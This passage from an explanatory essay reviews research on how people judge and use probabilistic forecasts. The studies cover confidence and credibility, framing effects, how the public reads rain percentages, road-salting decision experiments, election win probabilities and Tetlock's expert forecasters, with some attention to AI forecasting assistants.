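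People therefore have good reason to like definite forecasts, since a forecaster with good discrimination can often give them. But any forecaster can say 90%, and doing so reduces uncertainty only if the forecaster knows enough to justify the number.

The preference for 90% over 10% is harder to defend, because the two forecasts remove the same amount of uncertainty. Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015), a blog post about research by Bagchi and Ince, describes a similar effect. People thought a forecaster who gave team A a 70% chance of winning was more confident, thorough and trustworthy than one who gave it 30%. They also judged the 70% prediction more accurate, even though a 30% chance for team A means a 70% chance for its opponent if there are no draws.

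Bagchi and Ince's explanation is that people judge a forecast by how well it predicts the event it mentions. If so, how a question is worded can affect how much people trust the answer. Someone who asks whether a company will survive the year and hears 93% may be more impressed than someone who asks whether it will go bankrupt and hears 7%.

### People who accept uncertain advice

Most honest forecasts are uncertain, so honest forecasters would be at a disadvantage if people disliked uncertainty itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested whether they do in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice. In two of the studies, they chose between two advisers instead.

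Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not dislike advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice.

People might like such advice and still not follow it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested whether people followed advice when a bonus depended on their accuracy, in 12 later studies with 17,615 participants. In ten of the studies, American sports fans predicted a number, such as the total points in an upcoming football game. They then saw an adviser's forecast, and in most of the studies they chose whether the adviser's number or their own would count towards the bonus. The adviser was a statistical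 model in ten studies and a person in the other two.

Some participants saw only the adviser's best guess, for example 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, the participants who saw the range followed the advice more, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people who know sport is unpredictable may find a single number hard to believe. They also suggest that a range lets people check their own guess, so someone who predicted 70 points and reads that the range ends at 60 has a reason to change it.

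This is good news for forecasters who want to be honest about uncertainty, but it does little to help users tell good advice from bad. The effect of the range did not depend on the quality of the advice, so adding one could make poor advice more persuasive too. The studies also concerned quantities such as points and deaths. A yes/no forecast of 70% already expresses uncertainty, and these results don't show whether people would follow it more if it also had a range.

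People also differ in how they react to confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants who did badly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert, unless the situation itself suggested that the outcome was nearly certain.

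This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly than other students did. The two results may be compatible, since a person can enjoy thinking and still accept the first answer that comes to mind. Palmeira and Heath found their pattern in financial advice, product performance and sport, so their result is probably the better guide. It suggests that the confidence heuristic describes some people well and others badly.

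They also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An adviser could even gain by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more. This cue has some logic to it, since the base-rate forecaster's confidence never varies, but it is easy to fake. In the town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster could pick 20 days at random and forecast a 90% chance of rain on those days and 15% on the rest. On average, this forecaster would have a Brier score of about 0.30, much worse than the base-rate forecaster's 0.21.

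### A confident manner and an extreme probability

Students in Price and Stone's experiment preferred an overconfident stock adviser, while participants in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments were happy with uncertain advice. The results may differ because Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with more extreme ones, whereas Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with advice given with complete certainty. People may not believe such certainty when the event is plainly unpredictable.

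*The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a paper on climate projections, describes a "congruence principle" that would explain such disbelief. People want a forecast to be as precise as the subject allows. They expect a precise probability that a man born and living in the United States will reach a certain age, but would probably reject one for a "substantial drop" in unemployment "in the foreseeable future", because neither phrase has a clear meaning.

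Another explanation is that "confident" can describe either an adviser's manner or the probability they give. One adviser might say firmly that the chance is 70%, while another says hesitantly that it is 95%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews research on this difference. "I am certain" describes the speaker's state of mind, whereas "it is certain" presents the certainty as a fact about the world. People give different numbers for the two. For example, they might say "I am 70% certain" that a runner will win a race, but "it is 60% certain" that the same runner will win.

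Participants disliked advisers who said "I'm not sure" but accepted 70% forecasts, perhaps because an adviser who says "I'm not sure" is admitting to a lack of knowledge, while a 70% forecast may come from someone who has studied the event closely and found that it really could go either way.

A forecaster who says 70% firmly gets the same Brier score as one who says it apologetically, so there is nothing wrong with a confident manner in itself. The evidence is against giving probabilities more extreme than the forecaster's knowledge justifies. Forecasters can therefore keep their audience by stating an honest probability firmly. But users can't judge a forecast by the forecaster's manner, because an overconfident forecaster can sound as firm as a good one.

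### When people find out who was right

Confidence can also backfire once people see an adviser make mistakes. Tenney and her colleagues showed this with hypothetical eyewitness testimony in experiments from 2007 and 2008, which Sah and colleagues summarise. Mistakes badly damaged the credibility of confident witnesses but did much less harm to less confident witnesses. Tenney's group concluded that people assume a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy until they see evidence against it.

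These researchers call a witness well calibrated if the witness is "confident when right and unconfident when wrong". Forecasters would call this something closer to discrimination. Calibration in the forecasters' sense is much harder to judge from a few pieces of testimony.

Sah and colleagues tested the same idea with 184 people, mostly students, who estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length photograph, gave a ten-pound range and said how likely the weight was to fall in it. Some participants had an adviser who was about 95% sure each time, and others had one who was about 30% sure. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. They then saw five more photographs, without stated confidence or feedback,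 before rating their adviser.

A second study with 377 people used five photographs and gave only some participants free feedback on the adviser's accuracy. The table shows how participants who got feedback in each study rated their advisers' credibility, with higher scores meaning more credible.

| Adviser | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% sure, always right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
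| About 30% sure, always right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| About 30% sure, always wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| About 95% sure, always wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Participants cared most about accuracy, and they gave the lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. The size of the penalty was also sensible. Under the Brier score, saying 95% instead of 30% improves the score by 0.49 if the adviser is right and worsens it by 0.81 if the adviser is wrong, so the loss is about 1.7 times the gain. In the first study, higher confidence raised accurate advisers' ratings by 0.33 points and lowered inaccurate advisers' ratings by 0.61, a ratio of about 1.8. The close match is partly luck, since the ratio in the second study was about 4, but these participants were clearly not just rewarding confidence.

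The second study also included a group who got no feedback. They rated the confident advisers as more credible than the others (3.54 to 3.20) and followed their advice more. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting the adviser's estimate), they averaged 0.93 with confident advisers and 0.60 with the others. The accuracy of the advice made no difference because they had no way to judge it.

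A third group could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket, which was expensive because a participant could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Only 44% ever bought any. People with a confident adviser were less likely to do so (35%, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one), even though a confident adviser can do the most damage when wrong.

Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers' estimates and 42% of the way towards other advisers' estimates. Among those who bought feedback, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. The feedback may have made them less swayed by confidence, but because they chose to buy it, they may have been less swayed to begin with.

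The feedback in these studies was also much clearer than users of forecasts could expect. An adviser whose 95% confidence was justified would be wrong five times in a row only about three times in ten million, so participants who saw five straight errors could be certain that the adviser's confidence was unjustified. Forecasters A and B are much harder to tell apart. They lean the same way on every event, so if users learn only whether each forecast was right or wrong, the feedback is identical for both. Whenever the event happens, B looks both confident and right.

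### Judging a forecast after the event

Even when people know the outcome, their judgment of a forecast depends partly on its wording. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others’ predictions*, told 112 American participants about a student's prediction for a football game. Some read that the student gave University B a 30% chance of winning, and others that the student gave University A a 70% chance. University B won. The two predictions are equivalent, and both get a Brier score of 0.49, but 21% of the first group called the prediction wrong, compared with 52% of the second. The first group also rated the prediction as more accurate, with an average of 4.91 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.34 in the second.

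Yeung found a similar gap in accuracy ratings among students at a university in Beijing, and again with an election forecast. Across the experiments, the gap persisted even among people who saw both versions and agreed that the two meant the same thing. People seem to check first whether the event named in the forecast happened, and give the probability less weight than they should.

Another of Yeung's experiments shows how a forecaster could exploit this. A student predicted either a 70% chance that a proposition would pass or a 30% chance that it would fail, and participants rated the prediction's accuracy on a seven-point scale.

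| Wording | Rating if it passed | Rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| "70% chance it will pass" | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| "30% chance it will fail" | 3.79 | 3.74 |

If such propositions do pass 70% of the time, the first wording gets an average rating of about 5.0 and the second about 3.8. A forecaster who always names the more likely outcome will therefore look more accurate without knowing anything more. But the second wording is safer when the forecast turns out badly.

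Words can affect people more strongly than numbers. Teigen explains that phrases such as "it is doubtful" draw attention to the chance that something won't happen, while "it is possible" draws attention to the chance that it will. In an experiment with 258 people, a financial adviser said either that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had about a 20% chance of doing so. People found the adviser who had given the percentage more credible when the stock did rise, but preferred the one who had said "unlikely" when it fell.

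Many people also give forecasters too much credit for picking the winner. Psychologists asked 164 people to compare two pundits, one who had predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 percentage points and one who had predicted that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The first pundit's margin was off by 6 points and the second's by 4, but participants preferred the first.

This preference can be reasonable, since most people care more about who wins an election than about the margin. In a similar experiment with 443 people, the preference for the forecaster who picked the leader was weaker when the forecasts were about a game's half-time score, where being ahead matters less. But someone deciding whom to trust next time needs to know which forecaster is more skilled. When the researchers simulated a tournament from professional American football forecasts, forecasters who had picked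 the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those who had come closer to the margin. Closeness was therefore a slightly better guide, even for someone who cared only about winners.

People may also place special value on being exactly right. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) describes 16 studies by Berkeley Dietvorst of the University of Chicago. Participants' satisfaction fell sharply when a prediction went from exactly right to slightly wrong, but much less as the error grew further. When shown how likely each outcome was and asked to predict one, they tended to choose the most likely outcome, even if it risked a larger error.

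Suppose a parcel has a 40% chance of arriving on day 2 and a 20% chance of arriving on each of days 6, 7 and 8. Predicting day 2 gives the best chance of being exactly right, but the average error is 3 days. Predicting day 6 halves that chance but reduces the average error to 2.2 days. If people judge probability forecasts by whether they were right rather than by how far off they were, they will see little difference between a forecaster who gave 70% to something that didn't happen and one who gave 90%. The Brier score discourages overconfidence by penalising the second forecaster much more heavily.

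Naborn and Perfecto (2022), in *How Helpful is a Coin Toss?*, found a different mistake. They offered 278 people a choice between predictions from a model that was right 50% of the time and one that was right 30% of the time, and 78% chose the first. With two possible outcomes, the first model is no better than a coin toss, while the second is useful because someone who always bet against it would be right 70% of the time. Participants assumed that higher accuracy was always better and missed the information in a model that is usually wrong.

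People judge forecasts more leniently when they are given as ranges. In four experiments on floods and volcanic eruptions, *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) found that people considered a forecast accurate if the outcome fell within the range or on its edge. They paid little attention to how far the outcome was from the value the forecaster had called most likely. This favours forecasters who give wide ranges, just as credit for picking winners favours those who make bold calls. An audience could therefore push the same forecaster to be too cautious about how deep a flood will be and too confident about whether it will happen.

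### Invented advisers and short tasks

The experimenters decided how confident and accurate the advisers would be, so these studies show that confidence can mislead people, but not how often it does outside the laboratory. That depends on how many advisers are overconfident, whether better ones are available, and whether people have other ways to choose between them, such as a friend's recommendation or a published record.

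The tasks were also short. A person who judges five photographs in one sitting has little chance to learn from mistakes. Someone who uses the same forecaster for a year might learn to discount exaggerated claims, or might become more attached to an overconfident forecaster who had been lucky. Most participants also saw only a number or a sentence of advice, while users today can get several paragraphs of reasoning, which might expose a weak forecast or make it more convincing.

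Many of the studies relied on students or online workers, and many asked for opinions about advisers whose advice had no consequences. The sports studies by Gaertig and Simmons were an exception because they used real games and paid for accuracy. What people say about an adviser can also differ from what they do with the advice. In the second study by Sah and colleagues, participants gave a confident, accurate adviser a credibility rating of 3.54 when they got no feedback and 4.41 when they could see that the adviser was always right, which suggests some caution about an adviser they couldn't check. Yet they followed the advice about equally, moving 0.89 of the way towards it without feedback and 0.84 with it.

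## Surveys and decision experiments: how the public reads rain chances and election odds

In most of the laboratory experiments, participants knew exactly what the adviser was estimating, such as a stranger's weight or the total points in a football game. Weather apps and election websites usually explain less about what their forecasts mean. People who misunderstand a forecast will misjudge whether it came true, and surveys suggest that such misunderstandings are common. People misunderstand even rain percentages, which American media have published since 1965.

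### What "30% chance of rain" means

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast meant. Participants could choose between rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, and rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is the standard meaning. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the standard meaning, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. People in those four cities most often chose "30% of the time", and most often picked the standard meaning as the least appropriate.

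Some people gave their own explanations of a 30% chance of rain. Several thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin said that if you looked up and saw 100 clouds, 30 of them would be black.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute such misunderstandings to a missing reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

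Across all five cities, people who had lived with rain percentages for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the standard meaning (a correlation of 0.2). Dutch forecasters had used the percentages since 1975, but most people in Amsterdam still got the answer wrong. Official explanations may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service said on its website that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, and then explained 10–30% as rain "almost nowhere".

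The survey may understate how well the public understands rain chances, because "days like tomorrow" is an awkward phrase. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a review of 327 studies, cites later work in which Juanchich and Sirota offered people a different correct answer, that the given percentage of simulations predict rain in the forecast area. The vast majority then chose correctly. Research from 1980 also concluded that people understand "30% chance" well enough but are unsure what event it refers to, such as rain at their own house or rain anywhere in the area.

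### The road-salting experiments

Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, has tested whether people make better decisions when given probabilities. In her best-known task, participants run a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each day they see a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decide whether to pay for salt. If they don't salt the roads and the temperature falls below freezing, they pay a much larger penalty.

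To minimize average losses, a person should pay for protection when the chance of freezing is greater than the cost of protection divided by the penalty for an unprotected freeze. In a later task based on this one, protection cost $1,000 and the penalty was $5,000, so the threshold was 20%. At a 25% chance of freezing, doing nothing costs $1,250 on average. But there is no freeze on three out of four such nights, which makes gambling tempting.

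Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, gave some participants only the forecast temperature and told others the chance of freezing as well. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, summarises the results of this and similar experiments:

- Participants who knew the probability made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. Their advantage grew when the forecasts were less accurate.
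- The most common mistake was to gamble when the chance of freezing was low but still high enough to justify salting.
- Explicit advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions on its own, but it did help when participants also saw the probability.

Trust fell when forecasts missed, but it fell less among participants who had seen a probability. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, suggest that a miss seems "less wrong" if the forecaster had admitted it was possible. They also suggest that because people know from experience that weather forecasts are uncertain, a forecaster who says so may seem more honest.

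Giving probabilities may also limit the damage from false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used the road-salting task in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* to study how people respond to warnings after false alarms. Adding probabilities preserved trust better than reducing false alarms did, and it made people more likely to follow the warnings.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports more mixed results from a similar game. Probabilities were better at persuading people to take an unusual precaution, while a flat recommendation was better at persuading them to carry on as normal. Giving people both provided most of the benefits of each.

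Ripberger and colleagues conclude that simple probability forecasts do better than single-value forecasts "in almost all situations and by almost all metrics". The journal version of their review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes slightly more cautiously that average people can use probabilities, and generally make better decisions with them, if the information is presented well.

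The finding is consistent, but the evidence is less independent than the number of studies might suggest. Ripberger and colleagues reviewed 327 studies but cite 15 for their main claim about decisions, trust and understanding, and Joslyn is an author of at least eight of those. Britain's Met Office reached the same conclusion in *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), which relied heavily on the same review.

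### Using a number and judging it

People can misstate what a percentage refers to and still make better decisions with it, because deciding takes much less understanding than explaining the number. To decide whether to take an umbrella, someone needs to know only that rain is more likely at 60% than at 20%, and roughly which numbers are high enough to act on. People who misread the percentage in any of the common ways still rank the numbers correctly. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who chose the standard meaning, 54% among those who chose "time" and 51% among those who chose "region".

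The road-salting task is also clearer than a rain forecast. Participants know that the percentage is the chance of one defined event, a freezing night, and that this event determines whether they pay the penalty.

To judge a forecaster, users need to know what counts as a correct forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 30 of them, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A user who thinks 30% means it will rain for 30% of the day expects about seven hours of rain every day. To this user, the forecaster was wrong on all 70 dry days, and on any wet day when it rained for one hour or for twenty. The user may carry an umbrella on sensible days and still misjudge the forecaster's record.

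Experiments on decisions also mostly test whether good probabilities help, so they don't show that people would notice bad ones. Burgeno and Joslyn mention one earlier experiment that comes closer to testing this. The event happened half the time whatever probability the forecaster had stated, so the probabilities were worthless, and adding them had no effect. Participants may have noticed that the numbers were uninformative, but the experiment wasn't designed to find out, and the result could have other causes.

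### Whether daily weather teaches people whom to trust

If feedback can teach people to recognise a better forecaster, it should do so with weather. By the rule of thumb in the statistics section, a year of independent days would be enough to reliably tell an app that always gives the true chance of rain from one that is always 10 percentage points off. But a user would have to check both apps every day and record the forecasts and the outcomes.

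People do react to errors when they see the outcome straight away. In a 2023 experiment by Burgeno and Joslyn, 398 students used forecasts from historical records to make 130 decisions about whether to advise schools to close for snow. They trusted inaccurate forecasts less, although the effect was smaller if they also saw the chance of six or more inches. If a forecaster predicts two inches of snow and ten fall, anyone can see that the forecast was wrong and by how much, but rain after a 30% forecast doesn't clearly show whether the forecast was wrong.

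All these snow forecasts supposedly came from the same weather service, so the experiment didn't test whether people can learn which of two sources is better. The road-salting experiments don't show whether they can, either. In another study from Joslyn's laboratory, people saw snow forecasts from two sources at once and gave them equal weight in their own estimates. It is plausible that people learn from everyday weather to choose the more accurate forecaster, but these studies don't support that claim. The survey results give some reason to doubt it, since most people in Amsterdam still didn't know what rain percentages meant after decades of forecasts that used them.

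Stating probabilities could make it harder for people to learn which forecasters are good, because a miss may seem less wrong when the forecast included a percentage. That is fair to a good forecaster, whose 30% events should happen three times in ten, but people may also keep trusting a poor forecaster who gives percentages.

### When forecasts conflict

People who can't tell which source is best may consult several. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) give the example of someone whose three weather apps put the chance of rain at 60%, 30% and 25%. To test how people handle such conflicts, they asked participants to decide when to send blankets to protect alpacas in Peru from the cold. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them before a freeze cost $5,000.

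Participants first made 18 decisions with one forecast each and learned the outcome every time. They then made 12 decisions using graphs that combined several agencies' forecasts, without learning the outcomes. The instructions described all the agencies as reliable.

In the first experiment, with 156 participants, each graph covered seven evenly spread forecasts. The average participant gave about a quarter of the weight to the most favourable forecast and three-quarters to the least favourable. For example, if the forecast chances of freezing ranged from 10% to 50%, such a person would act as though the chance were 40%, rather than the average of 30%. Showing every forecast instead of only the outer limits made almost no difference.

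The second experiment, with 142 participants, used 19 forecasts that were close together and one outlier. Most people seem to have ignored the outlier when it was warmer than the rest. When it was colder, the average participant gave it some weight, but about 39% made decisions that suggested they had largely ignored it.

Leaning towards the worst case and following the majority are both reasonable when all the sources seem equally reliable, but neither helps users find out which source is right. A user who always leans towards the worst case gives the most influence to the most alarmist forecaster. Following the majority works well only if the forecasters' mistakes are independent. AI forecasting assistants often use the same underlying models and news sources, so three similar answers may provide little more evidence than one.

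People's descriptions of their own caution were also unreliable. The average participant sent blankets once the chance of freezing reached about 31%, well above the 20% threshold that would have saved the most money. One participant who claimed to always make the most conservative choice waited until the chance was about 40%.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

Election forecasts add a second source of confusion because they involve two similar-looking percentages. A candidate's expected vote share might be 55% while their chance of winning is 87%. To calculate the chance of winning from the expected vote share, a forecaster needs to know how far the result could differ from the estimate. If the possible results follow a bell curve centered on 55% with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the candidate has an 87% chance of getting more than half the vote.

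Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), tested how people understand a candidate's expected vote share and chance of winning. They told 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel about an imaginary Senate race between a candidate who shared the respondent's views and one who didn't. Respondents saw one or both numbers for the candidate who shared their views, then estimated both and said how certain they were about who would win.

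Those who saw only the chance of winning were more certain than those who saw only the vote share, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was larger when the candidate was ahead. The table shows the average estimates for the strongest forecast in the study.

| What respondents saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
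| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the forecast of an 87% chance of winning overestimated the margin, expecting a result of almost 65 to 35, but underestimated the chance of winning, which they put at only 70%. People who saw the vote share got the margin nearly right but put the chance of winning much too close to 50%.

Some respondents confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, as if an 87% chance of winning meant 87% of the votes. Only 0.6% of those who saw just the vote share gave an estimate that close to the matching chance of winning. Of all respondents, 38% gave the same number for both, though this includes the 17% who answered 50% each time.

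People may have turned 87% into 70% partly because they distrusted the forecast, not only because it confused them. Many forecasters had given Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning in 2016, so respondents had good reason to think such forecasts were exaggerated. Discounting helps if the forecaster is overconfident but makes a well-calibrated forecast worse, so users can't know how much to discount unless they know how well calibrated the forecaster is.

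The two formats were also not strictly equivalent. Some respondents who saw the vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken literally, that margin means a candidate at 55% is almost certain to win, which is a stronger forecast than an 87% chance of winning. This probably doesn't explain the main results, because showing the margin of error made no difference to people's answers.

These mistakes affect how people judge forecasters after the election. Someone who takes an 87% forecast to mean a landslide will think it was badly wrong if the candidate wins with 52%, although that result fits the forecast well. Someone who reads a predicted vote share of 55% as a near toss-up will be too forgiving of the forecaster if the candidate loses.

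### Whether election odds keep people at home

Westwood and colleagues also argued that win probabilities can reduce turnout, because people see less point in voting when the result seems settled. In the first study, about 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Because people can say they will vote without having to do it, the researchers designed a game in which voting cost money.

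The game had 1,171 participants, who started with $15 and played five rounds. In each round they joined one of two teams, saw both teams' expected vote shares and chances of winning, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Participants were 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote when a team's chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, and 6.9 points less likely when it was 40 points away. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

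It is unclear how well this applies to real elections. In the experiment, winning instead of losing was worth $4, so paying $1 to vote made financial sense only if the vote had at least a 25% chance of deciding the result. A player who cared only about money would almost never have voted. Real voters also have other motives, such as a sense of duty, and hear about an election for months.

Andrew Gelman accepted that win probabilities lead people to overestimate margins, but he was unsure whether they could change the result of an election. He is generally sceptical of claims that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, and many other things influence whether people vote. But he pointed out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. The evidence that people misunderstand the numbers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that forecasts reduce turnout.

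The researchers chose the game's forecasts at random, so players gained nothing by paying attention to them. Players saw the result after every round, but their response to the probabilities didn't change significantly over the five rounds. This isn't surprising, since five outcomes are far too few to show that a forecaster is bad.

### Other ways to show a probability

Some misunderstandings are easy to reduce. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend saying what the percentage refers to, for example that a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means it rains the next day in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this forecast. Ripberger and colleagues advise forecasters to put a number beside any verbal expression, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance)". Words alone are too vague. Grounds cites research in which different people took "likely" to mean anything from about 50% to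 100%, and "possible" anything from 0% to 100%. Mylne notes that the meaning can also depend on the event, since someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%.

Researchers disagree about whether to write "30%" or "3 in 10". Frequencies like "3 in 10" make it clearer which group of cases the number refers to, and in some experiments doctors and patients understood them better than percentages when comparing risks. But Grounds reports that both formats worked equally well when people made a decision from a single forecast.

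Pictures can also help. Many medical studies have found that people understand risks better when they see a grid of small figures with some coloured in. A quantile dotplot similarly uses dots to show a range of possible outcomes. It might show 20 dots along a temperature scale, each representing a 5% chance, so three dots below freezing would mean a 15% chance of a freeze. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) reports that in earlier studies, such plots led to better decisions than plots showing only an interval.

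Padilla and colleagues then added a statement of how confident the forecaster was. Participants used both kinds of information and chose more cautiously when the forecaster was less sure. An AI assistant could add a similar statement to every forecast, but this would help users only if the forecasts it marked as less certain were less accurate.

Showing more numbers doesn't always help. When Westwood and colleagues gave respondents both the vote share and the chance of winning, only 2.1% mistook the chance for a vote share, compared with 8.6% of those who saw the chance alone. But the first group's estimates of the candidate's chance of winning were less accurate, because they were closer to 50%.

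Better displays, such as showing a 90% chance as 18 dots out of 20, make a forecast easier to understand. But they don't show how accurate the forecaster has been, and they don't make an overconfident forecast any more accurate.

### Which domain is closer to asking an AI

The evidence on weather is more encouraging than the evidence on elections, and the two situations differ in ways that could explain this.

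| | Rain | National elections | Questions put to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Daily | Every few years | Varies, and often never checked |
| Familiarity with the forecasts | High | Low | Usually low |
| Partisanship | Usually little | Strong | Depends on the question |

Feedback and familiarity probably help people learn which percentages to act on, even if they can't explain what the percentages mean. Someone who has often carried an umbrella home unused has some feeling for a 35% chance of rain, but hardly anyone has a similar feeling for a candidate's chance of winning.

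Partisanship can lead people to misread probabilities. Westwood and colleagues found signs that respondents judged the race more favourable to the candidate who shared their views. Ripberger and colleagues cite four studies in which people misinterpreted probabilities that conflicted with their beliefs on subjects such as gun control and climate change. In one of them, people who were better with numbers were more likely to do this, so teaching users statistics may not solve the problem.

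Some questions people ask an AI are like questions about the weather. Someone who asks every week whether a train will be late gets quick feedback on a familiar event and has no political reason to prefer one answer. Other questions are about one-time events, such as whether a company will be sold or a law will pass, and are more like questions about elections. Alexander's question about a US–China treaty on AI was like an election question because it concerned a single event, he had no experience of similar forecasts coming true or failing, and he badly wanted one of the answers.

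## Historical records: forecasters who depend on an audience

Pundits, weather presenters and election modellers all need an audience. If ordinary people could recognise good forecasts, forecasters with large audiences should tend to be more accurate, and those who adjusted their numbers to please people should lose viewers or readers. Records going back to the 1980s can be used to check both ideas, though less cleanly than an experiment would.

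### Famous experts

In the 1980s, respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, which made the psychologist Philip Tetlock wonder what their expertise was worth. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock collected checkable predictions from a growing range of experts and waited to see which came true. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, 284 experts had given him more than 80,000 probabilities.

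Tetlock could score these forecasts fairly because each question came with a complete list of possible answers, according to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed the history of long-range forecasting. For example, a country's borders could stay the same, expand or contract, so someone choosing at random would be right a third of the time. Tetlock's experts barely beat random guessing, and most did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

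The experts were also overconfident. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, quotes an article in which Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, reports that events the experts called absolutely certain failed to happen 25% of the time. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.25, the same score the experts would have gotten by saying 50% every time.

Tetlock borrowed a distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. The foxes' forecasts were more accurate. But the experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Producers have a reason to choose hedgehogs as guests, because one big idea is easier to explain in a three-minute interview.

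This doesn't show that audiences made anyone overconfident. The experts gave Tetlock their probabilities anonymously, so they weren't performing for viewers. Confident people may seek out journalists, or journalists may seek out confident people. Either way, experts remained in demand despite being wrong about events they had called certain.

For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), a class at Hamilton College later scored 472 predictions by 26 named, prominent American commentators. Most of the predictions came from the run-up to the 2008 election, and only nine of the commentators did better than a coin toss. But each had only about 18 predictions, and with so few, a commentator who is right 70% of the time would fail a standard test against a coin nearly half the time. Many of the predictions also depended on the same election, so the ranking may largely reflect who expected a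 good year for the Democrats.

### Predictions that nobody can score

Tetlock could score his experts because he wrote the questions. Pundits choose their own words, and often choose ones that no outcome could contradict.

Open Philanthropy gives examples of both precise and vague forecasts. In 1972, forecasters expected the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Anyone can compare that with the measured figure, which was about 370. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others that year expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, the decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

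A separate problem is that vague words for probability make calibration hard to judge. A forecaster whose "likely" events happened half the time was well calibrated if the word meant 50% and badly overconfident if it meant 90%. Open Philanthropy mentions a possible example from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the military to assess a plan to invade Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy seems to have taken them as encouragement.

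A pundit can benefit from this ambiguity. Suppose that a recession starts in one year out of five, and a pundit warns every January of "a real possibility" of one. The pundit can say that the phrase meant at least 60% in a recession year and only 20% in other years. Scored on these readings, the pundit gets an average Brier score of 0.064. A forecaster with the same knowledge who honestly says 20% every year gets 0.16.

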